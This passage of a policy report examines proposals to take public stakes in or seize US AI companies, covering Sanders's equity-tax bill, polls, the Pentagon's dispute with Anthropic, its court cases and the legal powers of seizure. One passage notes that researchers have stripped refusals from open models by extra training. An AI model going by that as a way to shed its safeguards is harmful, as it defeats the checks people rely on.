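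The source of the cash is much less clear. Sanders told reporters that it would come from the companies' dividends, while admitting that many AI companies make no profit. Dividends go to all shareholders alike, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive its $350 billion. That is about three and a half times what Alphabet earned from all its businesses in the first nine months of 2026.

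The fund could sell shares instead. The bill provides only that payments must not require a sale, although Roll Call reported that the fund would not be allowed to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to sell shares regularly. Raising $350 billion this way would mean selling more than four times as much stock every year as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking debut, and would gradually reduce the fund's votes.

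The $7 trillion estimate depends on companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Half-stakes in those two were worth about $1.5 trillion in total in early December 2026, and 5% of that would give each person a little over $210. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI businesses of companies such as Google, and nobody knows what those AI businesses would be worth after a forced break-up. Congress would also have to approve the money, and could spend it on health care or housing instead of direct payments.

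### Prospects after the November elections

The Senate sent Sanders's bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026) lists no action since then. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, so a new version would have a better chance of a hearing.

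Sanders has put a pause on advanced AI ahead of the wealth fund. In a Senate speech on 2 December he called AI a national emergency, and in January he plans to reintroduce a bill that would impose the pause and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which can call executives to testify but does not write tax law. He has also promised several AI bills for next year (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*), and the wealth fund may be among them.

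Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. A compulsory transfer of half the companies is therefore very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. After that, it would depend on the 2028 elections and on whether the courts accepted such a tax.

### Trump's smaller stakes

Trump likes the idea of public shareholdings but has described them mainly as a way to make money. When reporters asked on 5 June 2026 whether the government might take stakes in AI companies, he pointed to its 10% of Intel and claimed that the country had made about $50 billion on the deal. He said the American public could become "a partner" with the companies, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He added that people would like AI better if they shared in its success, and that his economic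 views and Sanders's were in some ways not far apart.

In an autumn interview with TIME magazine, Trump flatly rejected nationalising the leading AI laboratories but, when asked about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, said he might take them, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In late November he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mint's *Maybe I should do it* reports.

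These remarks matter because the administration has already taken stakes in other companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted federal stakes in about 20 companies in June and in 41 by the end of November. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Congress did not approve these investments. Trump announced the Intel deal in August 2025, days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign, which shows how a president can press a company into agreeing.

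The AI companies themselves have small stakes in mind. Industry supporters have discussed 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI has discussed offering 5%, while Anthropic had held no such talks as of July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Stakes of this size would pay the public little. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that each year, every American would receive about $9 a year.

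Even a small stake could make the government reluctant to act against the company, as Kalash warned. A company that fears strict rules may value that reluctance more than the shares it gives up.

### Who would control the shares

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects mainly to political control of the models. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that he fears a government involved in AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks thinks public ownership would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already happening. He also blames the bill's appeal on the companies' leaders talking so much about mass job losses.

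Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, worries about conflicts of interest, because the government cannot be neutral towards AI companies it owns while it also regulates them, buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. He also rejects the comparison with the funds in Norway and Alaska, which Sanders uses as models. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports his argument that those governments invested income from oil they already owned or controlled. Sanders would reply that AI is a public resource too, which brings the dispute back to whether using people's writing gives them a claim on the model.

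The American Action Forum adds that the state would own half of every competitor. The bill would bar the commission from coordinating rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same legal goals. Large index funds already own shares in most listed rivals, though they have no duty to make them all pursue the same goals. The think tank also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep out newcomers.

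Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer by comparing the bill with what Trump is doing, not with a market free of government. They argue that companies that hand over shares voluntarily will get something in return, such as weaker regulation, and that the public may never learn what. A tax would apply to every company on the same terms, and an independent commission, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would keep the shares out of the president's control. They think the companies would gain too, since Anthropic's experience with its Fable model in June showed what an administration can do to a company without any such law.

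This answers DeHaven's complaint about favouritism well, but Sacks's objection less well. The commission's independence would depend on the courts enforcing the limits on dismissal, and Trump has fought such limits at other agencies. Even an independent commission would have political goals by design. A non-voting stake would remove most of Sacks's objection, but the conflict of interest would remain and Sanders would lose the control he wants.

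The two sides also disagree about whether slower progress would be bad. The American Action Forum expects fewer new products and less investment. The drop in investment is plausible, because an investor who expects to lose half of a successful company will back only projects that look about twice as valuable as those they would otherwise back. Sanders accepts slower development and considers the power to bring it about one of the bill's main benefits.

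### What the polls show

The widely reported finding that 69% of Americans support the transfer comes from a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. Verasight asked whether they supported legislation to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". It told 841 of them that the proposal came from Sanders and the other 849 only that it came from a senator. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports 64% support in the first group and 69% in the second. With groups of this size, the difference could be chance.

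| Group | Support when the question named no senator |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% |
| Independents | 77% |
| Republicans | 59% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 81% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% |

Republican support fell to 48% when the question named Sanders, which is still high for one of his proposals.

The question probably overstates how firm these opinions are. It did not mention that shareholders would receive no payment, that the companies might have to break up, or that the state would gain votes, and it had no "don't know" option. When Verasight included that option elsewhere in the same survey, the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 56% said they did not know enough to say whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of a model's safety.

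Another Verasight survey, of just over 1,000 adults in early June, gave people a list of AI policies and asked them to tick every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. A tax to fund a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9% ticked it, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The idea is clearly popular, but many people who approve of it when asked would not have asked for it themselves.

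American voters have become more wary of Big Tech since 2019. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters now see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. The share who see big government as the greater threat fell from 58% to 47%. People who distrust the companies do not necessarily want the state to own them, but their distrust weakens the argument that usually defeats proposals for state ownership in the United States, that government would be worse.

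### Signs that the demand is growing or fading

Reintroducing the bill in 2027 with co-sponsors from the Finance Committee would be a stronger sign of support in Congress than another speech, and a Republican co-sponsor would be a stronger sign still. A future poll would be better evidence of public support if pollsters told respondents that shareholders would get no payment and let them answer "don't know". If more than half still supported the transfer, companies should take the demand seriously even while Trump can veto the bill.

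Large profits at OpenAI or Anthropic would strengthen the claim on AI companies' wealth, because the promised dividend would begin to look achievable. A clear rise in unemployment in the jobs AI does best would also strengthen it. A long fall in AI share prices would weaken it by leaving less wealth to share, but would also make a government rescue, and with it a public stake, more likely.

DeHaven expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to investigate the stakes that Trump has already taken. If Congress finds that the government favoured companies it partly owned, that will be the best example both for opponents of public shareholdings and for Sanders's argument against arranging them by private deal.

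## Claims on the AI companies' military value, and whether a seized company would still work

Sanders wants the public to own shares in the AI companies. Military officials want the final say over how the armed forces use the models, and some forecasters expect the government to go further and direct the companies' research.

### Two forecasts from 2024

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought that AI could match human AI researchers by 2027 and far surpass people within a few years. He argued that a country with such AI could break into an enemy's networks and design new weapons so quickly that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He also argued that start-ups could not keep their model weights safe from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave something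 so powerful to a chief executive. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a project like the Manhattan Project, with a few hundred leading researchers working in a secure building.

Aschenbrenner thought the companies could stay in private hands, although many readers took his account as a forecast of nationalisation. He expected them to join a state-run research programme more or less voluntarily, and to end up with a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. This would be close to the limit of soft nationalisation, with the state running the research and private shareholders still owning the companies.

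Later that year Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, argued that a single government project was unlikely because the industry had tens of thousands of workers and more than $1 trillion of private money, and companies such as Google and Meta had built AI into the rest of their business. American officials also tend to believe that competition speeds up progress. Convergence Analysis listed thirteen groups of measures that would give the government control more cheaply. They ranged from mild ones, such as reports on large training runs, to severe ones, such as approval of customers, officials stationed inside the companies and seats on their boards. It expected the government to add these measures in response to events and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

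The two forecasts differ on whether a government would accept partial control of a weapon it considers decisive. If AI improves as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expected, contracts and licences look too weak, because a company could refuse to help when the government most needs it. If AI improves more gradually, officials have time to find and close gaps in their control.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the security case. In April, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that does this has already accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. It also cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese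 networks.

The main argument against state control is that an administration running the models could use them to watch its own citizens, and no company would be able to refuse. Supporters of state control answer that elected officials should set the limits because voters can remove them but not a chief executive. Both arguments came up in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

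American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit on military use and accept "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up all its limits except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do the first reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

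Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without its limits on use. It is disputed whether the law allows this.

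The two threats contradict each other, as the judge later pointed out. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused, and the government chose to exclude it. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Even so, on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

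Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers. A government that can buy a similar model from a rival has little reason to take a company over, and loses little by punishing it as a warning to others. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what the Pentagon would do if only one company had the model it needed. It does show that the officials involved were considering compulsion within about five months of the start of the contract talks.

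### The court cases

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems.

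The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. The judges also thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements, whereas Judge Lin found the opposite.

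Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith. National Law Review adds that a software supplier might be designated simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling seems to expose all of them to designation.

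On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that federal contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts until a court rules otherwise. The ban covers work for the Pentagon, not for the whole federal government.

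The designation has done Anthropic less financial harm than it feared. In March the company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In September the appeals judges noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban, and two months later it listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The Pentagon did not get what it wanted either. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, which goes beyond the two limits in the court record. Other parts of the government had meanwhile gone back to the company. Judge Lin cited news reports from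 April that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### Control over releases

The export restrictions that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 relied on a different kind of power. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed the company to obtain licences before providing the two models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The models returned on 1 July.

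The government's reasons are only partly public. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, but that they had given no specifics. According to The Cairo Review, press reports suggest the warning came from Amazon's cloud division, which runs Anthropic's models for many customers. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restrictions. There was no settled procedure for resolving such a disagreement, so officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised one.

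An executive order issued the same month had rejected any licensing system for new models and set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Export law let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement anyway. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 simply because the government asked it to.

These measures let officials control which models reached the public, and when, without the government owning a share. Buying or seizing Anthropic would have taken months of litigation, whereas the June directive took its best products off the market within days. This hurt customers as well as the company, and a foreign government that has lost access once has good reason to look for a model that Washington cannot switch off.

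The autumn brought a gentler approach. At the end of September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, which CNA lists from the White House's statement:

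- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board is to meet to review compliance.

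The accord leaves most of the checking to the companies, which hire their own auditors and have their directors judge the results. This puts little burden on them and gives the public limited assurance. The accord's first real test will be whether any auditor publishes an unfavourable finding, and how the government responds. The deadlines are promises without legal force, but all six companies have seen from the designation and the June directive what the administration can do to a company that displeases it.

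### How much further the government might go

So far the events of 2026 fit Convergence Analysis's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, though his date of 2027 or 2028 has not yet passed. The government has used contract terms, procurement bans, export licences, early access to models and a voluntary accord, but has not taken any frontier AI company into public ownership. Convergence Analysis seems to have expected a more orderly process, in which such measures would draw the companies closer to the state step by step. The harshest measure so far pushed Anthropic away from the Pentagon.

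The Cairo Review describes three stages of control before outright nationalisation becomes a serious option. First, the government obtains information about the models. Second, it requires its permission for releases. Third, it brings the companies into classified work, with priority claims on their hardware and output. By this account, the United States had reached at least part of the second stage by June 2026.

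The article names four developments that could push the government further:

- a model with an extreme capability, such as designing dangerous organisms, especially if its maker says that releasing it would be unsafe
- a major advance that officials learn about too late
- armed forces that cannot operate without the models
- a Chinese breakthrough

Military dependence matters most for the risk of seizure, because it would remove the alternative that Hegseth relied on in February. If a company with no substitute refused to do the work, the Pentagon would have to either give way or compel the company to do it.

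A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with AI far more capable than people. The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning rather than imminent policy.

China's government has much more power over private companies than Washington does, but it has preferred to direct its AI companies through licences, data rules, purchasing and access to computers. According to the same article, Chinese officials understand that a takeover could drive away the engineers the companies depend on.

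In early March 2026 Alex Karp of Palantir told a conference that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, its technology would be nationalised. Futurism reports that Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media. Karp's company sells software to the armed forces, so he gains if its competitors and suppliers cooperate with the military. But his argument is reasonable, because in that situation the government would have both of the usual motives for nationalisation and the public would have little sympathy for the owners.

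Answering questions online the day after Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman added that a government project did not seem very likely on the current path, and that he favoured a close partnership between companies and governments. OpenAI had just agreed its own deal with the Pentagon, so it had a commercial interest in such a partnership.

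According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, someone at the same session asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. "No," she replied. "We control which models we deploy." The contracts did leave that decision to OpenAI, but the limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that in practice the government can influence it without a contractual right to do so.

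### What a government could seize

Whether seizing a company would be worthwhile depends on what the government would have afterwards. The model weights are the easiest thing to take because they are files. The state could also copy them without stopping the company from selling the model.

Hegseth could have obtained most of what he wanted from Anthropic's existing model by changing the contract, without seizing the company. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, already ran on systems where Anthropic could neither see the questions nor alter the answers. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use.

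A seized model might still refuse some tasks because of its training. Researchers have repeatedly removed such refusals from openly available models with a modest amount of extra training, and a government with the weights could do the same or pay another company to do it. The retrained model might be less reliable than a version made by the original team.

A bigger problem is that a seized model would become outdated. A deployed Claude model does not change, and improving it means training a replacement. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier AI laboratory, estimates that a model taken today would fall behind the leading models within about three months. Within a year it might be worse than the models rivals sell and hobbyists run at home. This would matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, where the other side may have a newer model, but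 not for some other military uses, because armed forces often prefer a tested system to the newest one.

Data centres and chips would keep their usefulness for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity, so a government would have to deal with their landlords. It could also move capacity from an uncooperative company to a cooperative one without changing ownership. jhallard thinks this could take only weeks, provided that the second company could use the machines. Such a transfer would seriously threaten any company whose next model depends on having enough computers, and it is probably more practical than running a laboratory from Washington.

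A seized AI company would lose part of its value. Its customer contracts would pass to the US government, but customers could leave when those contracts ended. Foreign businesses would have particular reason to leave, since they would be sending their data to a company owned by the US government.

### Whether the staff would stay

If the government seized an AI company, its employees could still resign, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Whether the company still worked would depend largely on how much it lost if its best employees left.

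jhallard thinks it would lose nearly everything that makes it a leader. There is no written recipe for training a leading model. Researchers choose settings under time pressure, partly by instinct, and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. A few specialists know why earlier attempts failed, and much of that knowledge is in nobody's notes. The same people have the most freedom to leave, because many are already rich and care more about the purpose of the work than about another million dollars. Meta's experience suggests that a team is worth more than its members. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google on enormous pay packages, and by early 2026 it had still not caught up with the leading laboratories.

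The essay describes a hypothetical in which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic escalates until the government forces the company to make a version of Claude without refusals. Anthropic complies but takes twice as long as usual, because employees stop working late and cautiously put everything in writing. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganising. Investors become alarmed, the government has to rescue the company, and it ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind its rivals.

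The essay is a thought experiment, and one of its predictions already looks doubtful. It expects public fights with the administration and the loss of senior researchers to frighten investors, but Anthropic's valuation rose throughout its own very public fight. The more important claim, that staff would leave or slow down, remains untested because the Pentagon never compelled Anthropic's staff to do anything.

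The best evidence that staff might leave a seized company comes from OpenAI. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board reinstated him within five days. But they were defending a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares, and might not do the same over a military contract. According to Slashdot, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees did sign a letter in early 2026 urging their companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning, though, and the signatories were a small fraction of Google's workforce.

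Whether staff stayed after a seizure would depend as much on money as on principle. The staff options and restricted stock counted in Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation may have been worth as much as $400 billion. Cancelling those awards would remove the strongest financial reason to stay, but honouring them would be extremely expensive.

A secure government laboratory would lose some staff however much it paid, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who cannot normally get the security clearance that classified work requires.

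### When governments kept the staff on

Governments have taken over complicated enterprises without losing the people who ran them, usually by leaving the employer or the management in place.

| Enterprise | What the state acquired | Who did the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos laboratory, from 1943 | The US government owned the site and the weapons from the start | The University of California employed the scientists under contract for more than 60 years | The laboratory designed the first atomic bombs and is still a leading weapons laboratory |
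| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | The British government bought the aero-engine business after it became insolvent | The same engineers, with some called back from retirement | They finished the troubled RB211 engine, which entered service in 1972, and the company returned to private ownership in 1987 |
| Aramco, completed in 1980 | Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners in stages | The American companies went on running the oil fields for the state for several years | Saudi Arabia remained one of the world's largest oil exporters |
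| Venezuela's oil industry, 1976 | The state took over the foreign companies' operations | Venezuelan staff stayed, and the foreign companies sold technical help | It ran well until the government dismissed about 18,000 workers after a strike in 2002–03, and output has not recovered |

Rolls-Royce is the closest match to an AI company. Its value lay in what its engineers knew, its product was unfinished, and the state stepped in because the armed forces and airlines needed the engines. State ownership did not ruin Rolls-Royce, but Venezuela's state oil company, which had done well with its experienced staff, did badly without them.

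These examples show that a change of owner does not necessarily drive experts away, so the claim that a seized AI company would fall apart is too strong. They are weaker evidence about a hostile takeover. Rolls-Royce's engineers had been about to lose their jobs, and few other companies made large jet engines. Aramco's American staff kept their pay and their work. At Los Alamos, most of the scientists believed in the war effort when they joined, and only one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience before the bombs were dropped.

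A researcher at a seized AI company could join a competitor within days, perhaps for more money. The government could prevent this only by taking control of all the leading companies at once, a much bigger step, and some researchers would then go abroad.

A government that understood this would probably leave the company as the employer and direct its work by contract, as with the state-owned arms plants that private companies ran. Most staff might accept that if their work and pay stayed much the same. They would be more likely to resist if the government's purpose was to make them do work they had refused to do.

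### If AI does the research

AI models now write most of the code at the leading companies, and a government that seized one of these companies would also get the model that writes its code. That may reduce the staff's leverage. In early 2026, jhallard described the companies' work as mainly software development, and better coding models were already helping them build the next model faster. xAI's staff had reportedly been using Claude to write software until Anthropic cut off their access.

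For now, the researchers who decide which experiments to run and work out what went wrong remain essential. There are fewer of them than programmers, so each departure does more harm. A government would find it easier to keep 50 people happy than 5,000, but with so few, a handful leaving together could also do more damage.

The balance would change if models could also choose and interpret the experiments. Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 about how close models were to improving themselves without human help. If they reach that point, a government with the weights and enough computers could keep a seized company near the frontier with a small staff. In the oil model, a government that seizes a company loses the difference between what the company would have produced and what the state can produce by itself. Research done by AI would shrink that difference.

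If models could improve themselves, a company could no longer count on its researchers to make a seizure pointless. The models would also be more valuable to an army, so a government would have more reason to seize the company. Competition might still restrain the government, because rival companies would have self-improving models too and could overtake the one it had seized. How much protection that gives depends on how many companies are still close to the frontier by then. A company that had pulled well ahead would have less protection, because the government would have no substitute for it.

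## What the US government could lawfully take, and what it would have to pay

A president who wanted to seize an AI company would need legal authority, and the government would usually have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This takings clause requires payment but doesn't authorise seizures; that authority comes mostly from acts of Congress.

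| Power | What triggers it | Who decides | What the owners receive | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory purchase | A new act of Congress | Congress, with a court setting the price | Market value | North-eastern railways, 1976 |
| Seizure without a statute | An emergency | The president alone | The property back, if they sue and win | Steel mills, 1952 |
| Possession of a plant | A company's refusal of a compulsory military order | The president | A fair rent | Smith & Wesson, 1918 |
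| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | A national defence need | The president, usually through a department | The normal price of the goods or services | General Motors, 2020 |
| Closing a field to private owners | A new act of Congress | Congress | The value of any property taken | Atomic energy, 1946 |
| Export licensing | National security or foreign policy | The Commerce Department | Nothing | Anthropic, June 2026 |
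| Procurement ban | A supply-chain risk | The head of a department | Nothing | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Shares for money or permission | A company's need for either | The administration and the company | Whatever they agree | Intel, 2025 |

### Buying a company against its owners' will

Federal laws on compulsory purchase mostly cover land for uses such as roads and military bases, so Congress would have to pass a new law to acquire shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The owners would have little chance of defeating it by attacking its purpose, and the dispute would be about price. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that any conceivable public purpose is enough and that Congress may choose the means.

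The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923) that when property has a market price, that price is just compensation. For Anthropic, a court would start from the share price on the day of the taking. The date could greatly affect the compensation, because the price has swung widely since the company listed. OpenAI has no public share price, so each side would hire experts to value it. When Congress merged the bankrupt north-eastern railways into Conrail in 1976, the owners of Penn Central argued about the price for more than four years before settling for about $2.1 billion.

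At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, half of the company would cost $625 billion, close to the $700 billion that Congress authorised for the 2008 bank rescue. In March, when investors valued it at $852 billion, half would have cost $426 billion. If the government borrowed the $625 billion at 4%, it would pay $25 billion a year in interest, with no dividends from OpenAI to cover it.

All of that money would go to the existing shareholders, and OpenAI would still need cash to cover its losses. The government could instead buy new shares, so that the company received the money, but half of OpenAI would then cost twice as much, or $1.25 trillion. An investor who pays X for new shares in a company worth V owns X ÷ (V + X) of it, which is half only when X equals V.

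Neither purchase would give the government control, because the non-profit that holds 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints the whole board. Congress would have to take that right as well. Nobody knows how much a court would make the government pay for it, because the right has no market price of its own.

### Seizure on the president's own authority

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a planned strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents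 the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since become the usual test of presidential power. A president is strongest when acting with the approval of Congress, on uncertain ground when Congress has been silent, and weakest when acting against its wishes. Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because a seizure obliges the government to pay and only Congress can authorise spending.

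An order to seize Anthropic without a statute would probably fail for the same reasons. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and confiscate the property of foreign enemies during hostilities, but it does not let the government confiscate an American company. The steel case, however, protects companies only once a court has acted. The steel companies got their mills back in less than two months, but an AI company might lose its model weights in the first hour, and a court could not be sure that every copy had been returned.

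### Taking possession after a refused order

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the law on military conscription, lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If a company refuses or fails to fill an order, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and run it. The government must pay a fair rent, and the people responsible for the refusal can go to prison for up to three years.

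A similar provision in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, dates from 1916 and, unlike section 18, applies only in war or when war is imminent. Both provisions were still in the code in 2025. The War Department took over the Smith & Wesson revolver factory in September 1918, after its owners rejected a ruling by the wartime labour board.

It is unclear whether either law applies to an AI company, and no court has decided the question. Both cover goods and the plants that make them, and neither mentions services. A data centre could count as a plant or facility, but a model that answers questions over a network looks more like a service. Government lawyers could argue that a copy of the weights counts as an article.

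Pewee Coal is the leading case on what the government owes for a temporary seizure. The government took over most of the country's coal mines from May to October 1943 to avert a strike. It made the managers its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property". One small operator, the Pewee Coal Company, lost $36,128.96 during the seizure and sued for all of it. In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26, most of which covered higher payments to miners that the government had ordered.

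All nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine, even though the same people went on running it. They disagreed about whether it had to pay for the mine's losses. Four thought that a government that runs a business should bear its losses, as any owner would. Justice Stanley Reed thought it should pay only for losses that its own actions had caused, and his vote decided the case. The other four would have paid nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off.

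The choice between these rules could be worth billions of dollars to a company with losses like OpenAI's. If the government had held OpenAI for the third quarter of 2026, taxpayers would have covered its whole adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion under the first group's rule. Under Reed's rule, they would have covered only any part of the loss caused by the government's orders.

Compensation for a temporary seizure is normally the value of using the property, and the owner can sometimes claim for lasting damage too. In Kimball Laundry v. United States (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Omaha laundry could claim for customers lost during the several years the army used it. An AI company could make the same claim if its business customers moved to competitors during a seizure.

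### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property and condemn land. Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court in 1952 that the procedure was too cumbersome for the steel crisis. Congress let these powers lapse in 1953, so the Act no longer allows the government to seize a company.

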